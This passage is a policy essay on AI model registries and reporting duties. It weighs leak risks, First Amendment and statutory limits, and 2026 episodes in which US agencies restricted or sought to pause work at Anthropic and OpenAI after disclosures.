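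Small companies could still suffer because they have fewer lawyers to complete the forms, and McKernon and colleagues warn regulators not to overburden them. They may also lack access to officials. In August 2026 the White House kept its framework for testing new models private, and smaller laboratories complained, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). A company that can't read the rules is at a disadvantage even if nobody calls them a license. Regulators could remove much of that disadvantage by publishing the form and the criteria while keeping companies' answers secret.

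### Files that can leak

Hackers could break into an AI registry, as they did with the chemical security system, and learn who has access to the models and which safeguards failed in testing. Rivals could also use leaked training methods to catch up.

None of these registry plans would have the government hold the models themselves. *Responsible Reporting* also suggests splitting the information, so that a cybersecurity agency receives findings about hacking and a biosecurity agency receives findings about pathogens. A thief who broke into one agency would then get only part of the information. But splitting it can keep officials from seeing all of it together, as happened with West Fertilizer.

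One compromise is to keep a short central index of developers, models, compute and dates, and leave the most dangerous details with the companies. Officials could read a worrying test result at Saltmarsh's office and take away only a summary. This relies on the company preserving the original, so the law would need to require it.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from spotting errors in a register or judging whether officials are using it. O'Reilly, who had called for the confidential registry, later worked on public disclosure. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) compare standard AI disclosures to the financial reports that helped build trust in stock markets.

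### Speech and legal authority

The First Amendment limits the US government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that California probably could not require online businesses to write assessments of how their services might harm children and give those assessments to the state on request. The court objected that this forced companies to offer opinions on a disputed subject. A requirement to assess the catastrophic risks of an AI model might face the same objection.

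A duty to report basic facts is less open to legal challenge than a duty to assess risks. Companies routinely give governments their names, owners and addresses, and an amount of compute is closer to those facts than to an opinion about danger. If a court struck down compulsory risk assessments, a register of developers, models and training runs could well survive, which is a reason to put the two duties in separate parts of a statute.

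An agency also needs Congress's permission to demand the information. Hadfield and colleagues thought existing laws, including those on export controls, might let an agency start a registry. The 2023 order relied on a reading of the Defense Production Act that no court tested, and since 2024 federal judges have no longer had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Existing powers may therefore allow a survey, but a ban on using unregistered models would almost certainly need a new law.

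### When information turns into control

McKernon and colleagues write that their registry is not a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation. The same paper lists controls that a registry could later enable, including licenses, restricted access to powerful models and mandatory off switches. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) centers its August plan on binding federal safety standards. New York is already considering more controls, though its first law has not yet taken effect. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposal for audits by state-licensed auditors and possible limits on computing power.

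These ambitions are public, and governments can legitimately collect information to learn how to write better rules. Developers have more reason to worry if governments impose control without a vote or published rules. Two events in 2026 provide evidence on whether that fear is justified.

On 2 June, President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary government testing of the most capable models before release. The order followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. It stated that nothing in the relevant section authorized a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that both models were then unavailable worldwide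 for 18 days.

OpenAI then showed the government its plans for GPT-5.6 and, at the government's request, released the model on 26 June only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the program is voluntary "in name only", because companies had seen what happened to Anthropic. The center is a liberal think tank that often criticizes Trump, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime", as Fortune reported.

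The administration says that testing is voluntary and that the order rules out licensing. In July it was also considering an independent regulator that would vet models with help from industry, similar to Finra, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, with public disclosure and court review.

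Under a licensing rule, OpenAI would have legally needed permission to launch. It apparently could have launched without permission but waited 12 days, so the practical effect on that model was close to that of a license. One company's cooperation doesn't show what would happen to a company that refused.

It is also doubtful that reporting caused the control. The government already had its export powers, and Anthropic had announced Mythos's abilities publicly. OpenAI's preview gave officials time to ask for a limited release before the launch, whereas they had acted against Anthropic's models after people were already using them.

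Other developers will notice the cost. Suppose Saltmarsh earns $600 million a year from a model and thinks that telling officials about the model's hacking skills would add a 20% chance of an 18-day shutdown. The shutdown would cost it about $30 million in sales, so the expected cost of reporting is about $6 million, even if no customer leaves for good. The limits in Moran's bill might not help, because they let agencies use a report to prevent a risk to national security, and officials could describe an order like June's that way.

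The other test came in early December. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the government about weaknesses their AI had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages and payments. The National Security Agency (NSA) then asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a New York Times report cited in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The NSA had also wanted the encryption export filings.

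The companies replied on 5 December in a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They did not announce a pause. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

In this case the attempt at control did follow directly from a disclosure. The agency had a serious reason, since details of a broken code could help criminals and foreign governments. But it asked the companies to stop the research as well as to keep quiet. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), favored careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories.

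The companies' statement doesn't show that they refused everything the NSA asked, and the restrictions they described may have met some of its concerns. Still, because no published order backed the request, they could answer in public and keep working. They were in a strong position to do so as two of the world's leading AI companies replying together. A smaller developer that had reported the same discovery alone might have found it much harder to refuse.
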